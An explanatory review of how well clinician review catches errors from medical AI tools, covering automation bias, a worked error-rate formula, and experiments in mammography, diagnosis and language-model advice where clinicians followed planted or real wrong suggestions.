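# Human oversight of AI in medicine and drug safety: where clinician review fails as a safeguard

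## What is clinician review meant to catch, and how is its failure measured?

In clinician review, a qualified health professional checks an AI system's output before it affects a patient. Hospitals, drug companies and regulators often cite this review to explain why they allow a fallible system into care. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (Toro-Tobon, *Clinician in the loop*, 2026).

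Most of these systems are decision support software, which gives a clinician or safety reviewer a recommendation, score, alert or draft and leaves the decision to that person. A program may mark a suspicious spot on a chest X-ray, warn that a patient is at risk of sepsis, or draft an answer to a patient's message. In pharmacovigilance (the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mostly after they are on the market), software helps process reports of suspected side effects. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in clinicians' work from making decisions to reviewing them, with the clinician as the "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises what the software produced.

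Clinician review can fail when the reviewer accepts wrong output or overrules correct output. It can also fail over months or years, as errors become rare and reviewers lose the ability to notice them at all.

### One output, from model to patient

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the example of a tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions, computes a probability of haemorrhage and flags the scan if that probability is above a threshold. A radiologist or emergency clinician then opens the scan, compares the flag with the images and decides what to do, often within minutes.

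At this point the clinician can accept the flag, reject it, or edit it (there is a bleed, but in a different place). A hurried clinician may also click "confirm" without really looking. The workflow can also keep a clinician from looking. A scan without a flag may sit at the bottom of the list for hours, and Gaube and colleagues note that fully automated triage could leave people with very little part in the decision. Later, a senior radiologist may audit past decisions, and a safety officer may watch for drift, the gradual change in a model's accuracy over time. Gaube and colleagues call checking a single patient's result real-time oversight and reviewing accumulated results systemic oversight. Systemic oversight can protect future patients, but it usually comes too late for the patient whose bleed the tool missed.

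A doctor or nurse can likewise send a drafted reply to a patient, change it, discard it, or send it after only a glance. Errors in text pose a further difficulty because the error may be a missing sentence. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that turns a consultation into a written note, warns that omissions and shifts of emphasis are not always apparent from the generated text. A reviewer who reads only the draft will see a fluent note that looks complete. To spot the gap, the reviewer has to remember the conversation, and AHRQ points out that people retain information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it.

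Rejecting an AI output can also create more work and legal risk for the clinician than accepting it. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and could be held liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right.

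### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Documents on AI oversight use three similar phrases for different arrangements. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means the system acts and a person monitors it, samples its output or handles exceptions. Human-in-command means human authority over the whole system, including its purpose and whether it should run.

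*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example of all three from clinical trials. In the human-in-the-loop example, software screens possible participants for eligibility and a researcher confirms its selections. In the human-on-the-loop example, a system processes reports of non-serious adverse events by itself and passes on those it cannot handle, such as reports with coding discrepancies or doubts about seriousness or causality. In the human-in-command example, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions of safety risks, which is hard to tell apart from human-in-the-loop. The distinction is clearer if "command" means control over the system and "loop" means review of each output, since a hospital board can have full control over a tool even if nobody reads its individual outputs.

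The arrangement determines which errors a person can catch. If the adverse-event system files a serious case as non-serious and doesn't flag any doubt, then under the on-the-loop design no reviewer, however attentive, will see the case unless it falls into a sample. Some systems have no reader at all at the point of care. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial of an autonomous system that screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, without a specialist also reading the images. The system detected 87.2% of those with the disease, and the roughly one in eight it missed had no second reader at that visit.

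### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when cockpit computers already calculated fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed malfunctions and recommended or carried out decisions. By 1996, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues were writing about countermeasures in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. In a later study of pilots flying simulated scenarios in highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that a pilot relies on the computer when he should check the aircraft.

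This produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the system, as when the radiologist in the CT example reports a bleed because of a false flag. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no warning, as when the radiologist skims an unflagged scan and misses a real bleed. Missed disease can also result from an error of commission. If the tool labels a scan "normal" and the doctor therefore sends home a patient who has a bleed, the doctor has acted on wrong advice.

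Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran the experiment that researchers on medical AI built on. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computerised aid and half using only their instruments. The aid monitored the systems and recommended decisions, and it was highly but not perfectly reliable. The volunteers without it did better. Students on a simple simulator are too different from radiologists for the size of the effect to mean much for medicine. The comparison between people with and without the tool is still relevant, because it showed that even a good tool can make results worse.

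Training does not obviously solve this problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency, the poor monitoring of automation, occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Alberdi and colleagues, who studied alerting systems in a health-care setting, object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause with an obvious cure. People miss what a system failed to flag for several reasons, and retraining addresses only some of them. A measured miss therefore shows that the check failed but does not identify the cause.

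### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers are enough to describe how a review performs. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer lets through. Let *f* be the false override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

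final error rate = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The error rate after review includes both the AI errors that the reviewer misses and the correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer misses 40% of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer misses 40 of them. The other 900 are correct, and the reviewer makes 18 of them wrong. The error rate after review is therefore 4% + 1.8% = 5.8%. Review has reduced the number of errors from 100 to 58, but the reviewer introduced nearly a third of those 58.

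The formula assumes that whoever catches an error also corrects it properly. That is automatic when the answer is yes or no, but a doctor who sees that the AI has a diagnosis or dose wrong can replace it with another wrong one. If that happened to one caught error in ten, the final error rate in the example would rise from 5.8% to 6.4%. The formula also counts every error equally, though a missed haemorrhage does more harm than a needless second scan. Finally, a person's *m* is not fixed and may well depend on *e*, since people searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare (the low prevalence effect).

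Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians accept an AI's output, but that rate alone doesn't measure how well they check it. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers of the same yes-or-no system, which is wrong 10% of the time.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False override rate | Outputs accepted | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
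| The worked example | 40% | 2% | 92.2% | 5.8% |
| Never makes a mistake | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90% | 10% | 90% | 18% |

A flawless reviewer and a random one can accept the same share of outputs. A high acceptance rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is reading its outputs, and a lower rate may reflect careful or arbitrary review. To tell which, one must know whether each output was right. Similarly, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, notes that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not by itself demonstrate effective oversight.

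### What a study needs in order to measure deference

Deference here means how far wrong advice lowers a clinician's performance below its unaided level. To measure it, a study needs a known right answer for each case, the reviewer's unaided performance on comparable cases, and a mix of right and wrong advice. If all the advice is wrong, a reviewer who rejects everything will look perfect, and if all of it is right, the study cannot show whether anyone would catch a mistake. Measuring errors of omission also requires cases in which the system withholds a recommendation. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on testing healthcare AI, proposes including such cases.

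*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) met nearly all of these requirements. The researchers asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but set it to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and these initial answers supplied the unaided baseline.

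In the first block, participants' final answers were 81.45% correct, less accurate than the AI alone would have been. Even if they had missed every AI error, those misses would account for only 10 of their 18.55 percentage points of error. The rest must have come from overriding correct advice, so their false override rate was at least 9.5%. In the last block, all the advice was wrong, so the final error rate, 41.7%, was also the miss rate.

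Not all of that 41.7% is deference, because some participants would have misjudged some heart sounds without any help. Unaided accuracy, the baseline, did not decline significantly across the blocks, and in the last three it was higher than accuracy with the AI, so the bad advice had made participants worse. Only 12.5% of them reported afterwards, unprompted, that the system's reliability had declined. The study tested one narrow task in a laboratory, and the AI's accuracy fell to zero far more abruptly than it would in most real malfunctions. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so they could not separate the effect of that mismatch from the effect of the wrong advice. Participants who had answered alone first got 52% correct in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at once, so asking for an unaided answer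 may have changed the behaviour under study.

Right answers are harder to establish in medicine than in a flight simulator. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, uses the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis requires that at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow be clonal plasma cells. Experienced haematologists disagree about which borderline cells count. If a study labels these cells by majority vote, its data no longer show the disagreement. A reviewer who rejects the AI's label on a borderline cell may then be recorded as overriding a correct output, even if another panel would have counted the rejection as catching an error. Researchers can reduce this problem by deliberately planting errors in AI output for cases where the answer is clear. But the resulting miss rate applies to the kinds of errors they planted, which may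 be more or less obvious than those a real system makes.

Schlicker and colleagues offer two standards for success. The clinician with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. The reviewer in the worked example meets the first standard, since the 5.8% error rate with review is lower than the AI's 10%. Whether the reviewer meets the second depends on the clinician's error rate without the tool, which the formula does not include. If that rate is 4%, the clinician makes more errors with the tool than without it. For the same reason, Sánchez concludes that a model's accuracy cannot establish its benefit, and that researchers should measure clinicians' performance with and without the model.

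### What a working check requires

Several groups have tried to list the conditions under which a person could realistically catch an error. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who name knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information. This last condition is easy to overlook, but it probably accounts for much of a reviewer's ability to catch errors. A radiologist can check an AI flag against the scan, whereas a doctor who sees a risk score without the information behind it can only agree or rely on a hunch.

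Deployment tends to reduce the time available for review, since hospitals often buy these tools to save time. AHRQ notes the irony that clinicians may have to review less carefully to get the promised reduction in workload. Relying on a tool can also erode clinicians' skill at working without it, which is known as deskilling. The endocrinologist in the thyroid nodule case formally has authority, but using it requires documentation and carries legal risk. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

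In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a 2024 commentary in *JAMA*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter concluded that clinician vigilance is a weak safety barrier, because even conscientious people are prone to error. They suggest design strategies to make human vigilance more effective and do not propose abolishing review. Later writers have been harsher. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, calls human-in-the-loop oversight more symbolic reassurance than substantive protection, and Toro-Tobon argues that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

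The commentators' arguments show that review is likely to miss errors, but not how many. In the heart-sound experiment, participants given advice that was always wrong still answered correctly 58% of the time, which suggests that "symbolic" is too strong, at least in a quiet room. The result also suggests that nobody should count on a "final filter" to stop most errors when a system breaks down. Some people who work with these systems, interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, worried about tools that demand constant human attention, such as a system that obliges a clinician to cross-check every highlighted area of a chest X-ray. They preferred to reverse the roles, with software running in the background and checking the clinician's own reading for mistakes.

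## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from imaging and prediction software?

In experiments with software that classifies images or predicts risk, clinicians followed wrong advice between a third and nine-tenths of the time. The range is wide partly because some experiments did not measure how clinicians performed without the software, so their counts include errors the clinicians would have made anyway. Much of the research concerns mammography, where a biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows who had cancer.

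### Mammograms with invented advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that were presented as coming from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, on the standard scale that runs from a normal breast to a highly suspicious finding. The category helps decide whether a woman goes home, returns for another scan or has a biopsy. The interface appeared to evaluate each image and then laid a heat map over it, as shown in screenshots in the publisher's announcement, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

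The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group gave the correct category. It also includes each group's average experience, taken from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Readers | Average experience | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
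|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The miss rates were therefore about 80%, 75% and 55%. With 30% of the advice wrong, the review formula gives a final error rate of roughly 38% for the inexperienced group, 36% for the moderately experienced and 29% for the very experienced. Accepting every suggestion without review would have produced an error rate of 30%. Only the five very experienced readers improved on that, by about one percentage point.

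Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without advice, so these numbers don't measure how far radiologists defer to AI, although they are widely cited as if they did. The 60-point gap in the inexperienced group combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If right advice did no harm, unaided accuracy was at most about 80%, and it may have been much lower. The harm from wrong advice is therefore below 60 points, but the experiment doesn't show how far below.

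The software's error rate was also much higher than a hospital would tolerate in a product it bought, and choosing the wrong category does not always mean missing a cancer. The readers worked on old images, so their answers did not affect any woman's care. They also read faster as the session went on, which could reflect growing trust in the system, though people speed up on most new tasks once they know the interface.

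### Respiratory failure, with a baseline

A randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in *JAMA* in 2023, provided a baseline by also testing clinicians without AI. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases had no AI input, the next six included AI predictions, and the last included the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had systematically biased.

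Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, so clinicians who saw the biased predictions were still right about 62% of the time. This drop is much smaller than the mammography gap suggests, and it is a better estimate of how much clinicians defer to the software.

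The harm from bad predictions was nearly four times the benefit from good ones. If a hospital's software behaved like the biased model for about one patient in five and like the standard model for the rest, the harm would cancel out the benefit.

The study also tested explanations as a remedy. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of their models visible so that clinicians could review it. Jabbour's team gave 226 participants image-based explanations alongside the predictions, while 231 saw the predictions alone. With the standard model, explanations brought the gain over baseline to 4.4 points. With the biased model, they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, a difference that could easily be chance. Jabbour argued in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation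 and what it is meant to convey.

The cases were written, so no patient was at risk. Each person assessed only two cases unaided, which is a weak baseline for an individual but a solid one across more than 450 people. The errors were more realistic than those in the mammography experiment, because a hospital could plausibly buy, without knowing it, a model that is biased for a recognisable group of patients.

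### Wounds, skin and the size of the effect

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 223 physicians and nurses could judge maceration, the softening of skin that stays wet too long, in photographs of wounds. Participants assessed images unaided and then with a neural network's recommendations, some of which were wrong. Across 1,338 decisions, the odds of a correct answer were ten times higher when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong.

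An odds ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten, not the number of correct answers. If clinicians were right 40% of the time after wrong advice (odds of 2 to 3), they would be right 87% of the time after correct advice (20 to 3). The effect is still very large, and larger than that of any participant characteristic. Compared with the unaided baseline, though, the AI made no clear difference overall, because it improved about as many answers as it spoiled.

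The instructions given to participants may have inflated their deference. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking on the same wound task, reports that participants were told to expect a recommendation but not that it could be wrong. Clinicians in a hospital would normally know that it could be.

AI advice changed dermatologists' accuracy far less in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment also with 223 participants. They classified 24 cases, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. Correct advice raised it by about 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by about 7%. Incorrect advice again had the larger effect per case, but both effects were small.

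General practitioners followed wrong advice far more often than the dermatologists did. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot survey, 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. When the tool was right, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When it was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed with its diagnosis, and only 14% chose the right management plan despite it. GPs spend much less of their time on skin disease than dermatologists do, and a clinician without a firm view of a lesion has little reason to reject a confident diagnosis. This difference in experience probably explains more of the contrast than the software does, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

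### Real software and its own mistakes

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that Lunit's commercial mammography software had actually made, rather than planted errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged; the software was right about the other 32.

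Reading alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed, compared with 39% when using the software. Out of 14 cancers, that is a fall from about ten to five or six. These were errors of omission, and the difficulty of seeing the cancers doesn't explain the 32-point drop, because the median reader found more of the same cancers unaided.

By contrast, in the cases that the software had wrongly marked, specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such normal mammogram, on which the software displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall without the AI, and two did so with it. Low scores like these may have reassured readers even as the marks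 drew their attention to those areas.

Both changes could also have occurred if readers simply recalled fewer women the second time, since they would then miss more cancers and clear more healthy breasts. Everyone read unaided first, so the design does not exclude this explanation, though the eye-tracking data count somewhat against it. On cancers that the software had missed, readers looked at fewer points (0.44 per second, down from 0.47), whereas correct suggestions did not change how they looked at the images. The difference is small, but it appears in the cases where automation bias would be expected.

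In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that the 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and that the software improved their overall ability to separate cancers from healthy breasts by 4%, with no change in sensitivity or specificity. This shift in attention is efficient when the software marks the right areas, but if it misses a cancer, radiologists spend less time on the part of the breast that contains it.

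Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms under several conditions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but not absurd. When radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). Giving their own reading first hardly helped, as they then abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Heat maps roughly halved both rates, unlike the explanations in Jabbour's study.

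Half of the women in the Milan set had cancer, and the researchers say the result shows the direction of the effect but should not be used to estimate how often it happens in screening. The same caution applies to Taib's set, in which the software was wrong in 47% of cases. Radiologists who notice that a tool keeps failing may grow suspicious of it, so these experiments may understate how often they would defer to a tool that seldom fails. The experiments may also overstate the total harm, since a tool that seldom fails gives few wrong suggestions to follow.

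Clinicians' readiness to follow software can improve diagnosis when the software is accurate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images from inside the ear, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, which led to the correct diagnosis in 379 cases and a wrong one in 16. In the 104 cases where they did not adopt the AI's answer, they ended up right in 33. The same readiness to switch would look dangerous in a study that planted errors in a third of the AI's output.

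None of these experiments could harm a patient or expose a clinician to a complaint. Even *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* could only imitate the pressure of a ward, by having intensive-care doctors examine a mannequin while an experimenter playing the nurse asked for a prescription. Real consequences might make clinicians check more carefully, or might make them reluctant to overrule the software, as in the thyroid nodule case. Real wards also have interruptions that a quiet reading room lacks. The experiments cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

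### What experience protects against

Senior clinicians resist false alarms better than junior ones. The clearest evidence comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) with and without AI. The AI sometimes flagged harmless variations in the vessels as aneurysms. In 30 readings of such cases, inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without AI, but only seven with the false finding on screen. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

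Dratsch also found that less experienced readers were more biased when the supposed AI suggested a category higher than the true one. The average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. But across all cases with wrong advice, whether too high or too low, the very experienced readers still gave the wrong category more than half the time.

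Seniority seems to help much less when the software misses something. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years in the job, but when they used the software, they overlooked almost half of the cancers it missed that they had been able to find without it. In an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser pointed out that experienced readers judged false prompts well but were still misled when the software failed to flag a cancer. A likely reason is that a false flag marks a specific spot, which an expert can inspect and dismiss in seconds, whereas the only defence against a missing flag is to search the whole image as thoroughly as if the software were not there. Taib's study had no group of beginners, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

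The groups were small, so these results call for some caution. Dratsch's study had five very experienced readers. Pesapane's had two radiologists at each level of experience, and the gap was between 41.7% (25 cases) for the least experienced and 30.0% (18 cases) for the most experienced.

Larger samples suggest that correct decisions depend on skill at the particular task, which years of experience only partly reflect. In the wound study, people who had done well on the unaided images had 2.4 times the odds of a correct decision, compared with 1.9 for those with longer work experience. Participants' trust in AI made no significant difference, which weakens the case that warning against over-trust would solve the problem. The GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

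Experts also gain less from good advice. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI assistance improved accuracy least among dermatologists and most among non-dermatologists, including primary care providers. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with about 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected it, they were right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents, but they were still wrong more often than right. The clinicians most likely to catch a bad suggestion therefore also reject more of the good ones. A department that uses AI to make up for a shortage of specialists would be giving it to the clinicians who benefit most when it is right and are least likely to catch its errors.

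### From early computer-aided detection to screening trials

Breast screening faced this problem for years before deep learning. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to consider. US regulators approved it, insurers paid for it and clinics adopted it widely. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the assumed benefit, as Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. Some studies found that introducing CAD could make radiologists perform worse.

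People usually blame weak technology for the disappointing results of computer-aided detection (CAD) across whole populations. Pesapane and colleagues suspect that readers also contributed by relying too much on CAD's marks and second-guessing their own correct first readings. Newer experiments make this plausible, but it is still an after-the-fact interpretation, because population-wide results don't show which readers deferred to which marks.

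The best trial of modern software, MASAI, had different results. The trial, whose three analyses Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that readers missed because the software didn't flag them would tend to appear between screening rounds, as interval cancers. These were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), a difference compatible with chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so there was no sign that readers were accepting large numbers of false flags.

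Unlike the laboratory studies, MASAI involved real patients, radiologists doing their ordinary work and software that made errors at its natural rate. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm. It also could not measure how often radiologists deferred to the software, because each woman's mammogram was read under only one of the two procedures. About one in five cancers in the AI group were diagnosed after a clear screening result, and the trial cannot show how many of those a radiologist would have spotted without the software.

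The results of Taib's experiment and the Swedish trial can therefore both hold. Suppose the software misses ten of 100 cancers. Readers who behave as Taib's did would find about seven of those ten when working alone and four when working with the software. If the software's marks also help them find at least four extra cancers among the other 90, the screening programme finds more cancers overall, even though its readers now miss most of the cancers that the software misses.

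## Do doctors catch the errors of language models?

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the breast, but a doctor checking a paragraph from a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has to pick out its claims, test each one and think of what is missing. Doctors often miss the errors. In one experiment, primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors in messages that AI had drafted for their patients. In another, doctors given ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic cases than doctors given sound advice. Neither experiment included doctors working without AI. A third did, and it suggests that doctors who agree with wrong advice would often have given the same wrong answer on their own, because doctors and language models get some of the same cases wrong.

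### Why prose is harder to check than a score

A sepsis score is a single claim about a patient, but a language model's assessment may contain a diagnosis, several supporting findings, a drug, a dose and a follow-up date, and any of these can be wrong while the others are right.

A language model's answer also includes reasons for its conclusion. Suppose a model attributes a child's vomiting and stomach pain to a virus. The child does have both symptoms, and a virus could explain them, but so could diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. If the answer leaves out the child's thirst, it gives the reader no reason to consider that diagnosis. With a heat map on an X-ray, the reader can at least still see the rest of the X-ray.

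In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) warn that a well-written answer can make a difficult case seem settled even when the model has worked from incomplete information. One of their concerns is that when two sources in a patient's records disagree, a smoothly written summary prepared before surgery may leave out the disagreement, which may be exactly what the surgeon needed to see.

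Doctors also can't rely on a model to indicate when its answers are uncertain. Barone and colleagues cite a test in which twelve models answered medical questions well but had trouble identifying when information was missing or the answer was unknown. In another test, models from four families tended to overstate their confidence. In some analyses, asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers gave a better indication of uncertainty, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

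Good writing doesn't show that a reply is accurate either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 health professionals judged replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. The model's replies scored higher for empathy and readability, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

Doctors may therefore defer more to prose than to a score, but none of the experiments described here tested this directly by presenting the same wrong advice in both forms. The nearest evidence comes from breast imaging. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors saw estimates of cancer risk from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, some of them deliberately wrong. They chose the right management in 84.0% of 150 assessments with a correct estimate and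 in 67.3% of 150 with a wrong one. Their accuracy on the BI-RADS scale fell from 72.7% to 62.0%. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, where readers saw only a category and a heat map, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell by about 60 percentage points on the same scale. In both experiments, the least experienced readers lost the most accuracy. These results don't support the idea that prose is worse, but the cases and errors differed too much to show that it is safer.

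### Forty-four doctors, six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

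Half of the doctors had access to the model's unaltered advice. The other half had access to advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The trial's registration (*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva) describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

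In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors named three possible diagnoses for each case, listed the findings for and against each diagnosis, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The diagnosis that doctors ranked first was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice, a somewhat wider gap of 18.3 points after adjustment.

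These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice, so they understate the gap between the groups on the three with flawed advice. The trial's abstract does not give separate results for the two kinds of case. If both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the gap on the other three cases would be twice the average, or about 23 points on the unadjusted scores and 28 on the adjusted ones. For the first-ranked diagnosis, it would be about 29 points unadjusted and 37 adjusted.

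Scores varied more with partly flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points) than with unaltered advice (19.7), which fits this reading, because doctors would do badly on some cases and normally on others. The estimate would be too high if spotting a planted error also made doctors distrust the sound advice, because part of the gap would then come from cases where the advice was sound.

Participants could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did. The advice can't have misled doctors who never looked at it, so its effect on those who did was probably larger than the group averages. A hospital system that displays its suggestions on every patient's record would reach more doctors than an optional one.

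The 20-hour course did not fully protect the doctors from the model's errors. How much it helped is unknown, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost twice as many points, or the same number.

### Deference to a machine, or plain misinformation?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial's result resembles the known effect of misinformation on reasoning. On this view, a wrong suggestion makes doctors do worse whether it comes from a person or a machine. The Lahore doctors might have done just as badly with a colleague's wrong opinion or a misleading referral letter. If so, "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect.

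The trial's design cannot rule this out. Showing that the machine made a difference would have required giving some doctors the same errors from a human source. The trial also had no group without AI, since the registration lists only two groups, both with access to ChatGPT-4o. The gap between them therefore combines the help from sound advice with the harm from flawed advice, as in the mammography experiment.

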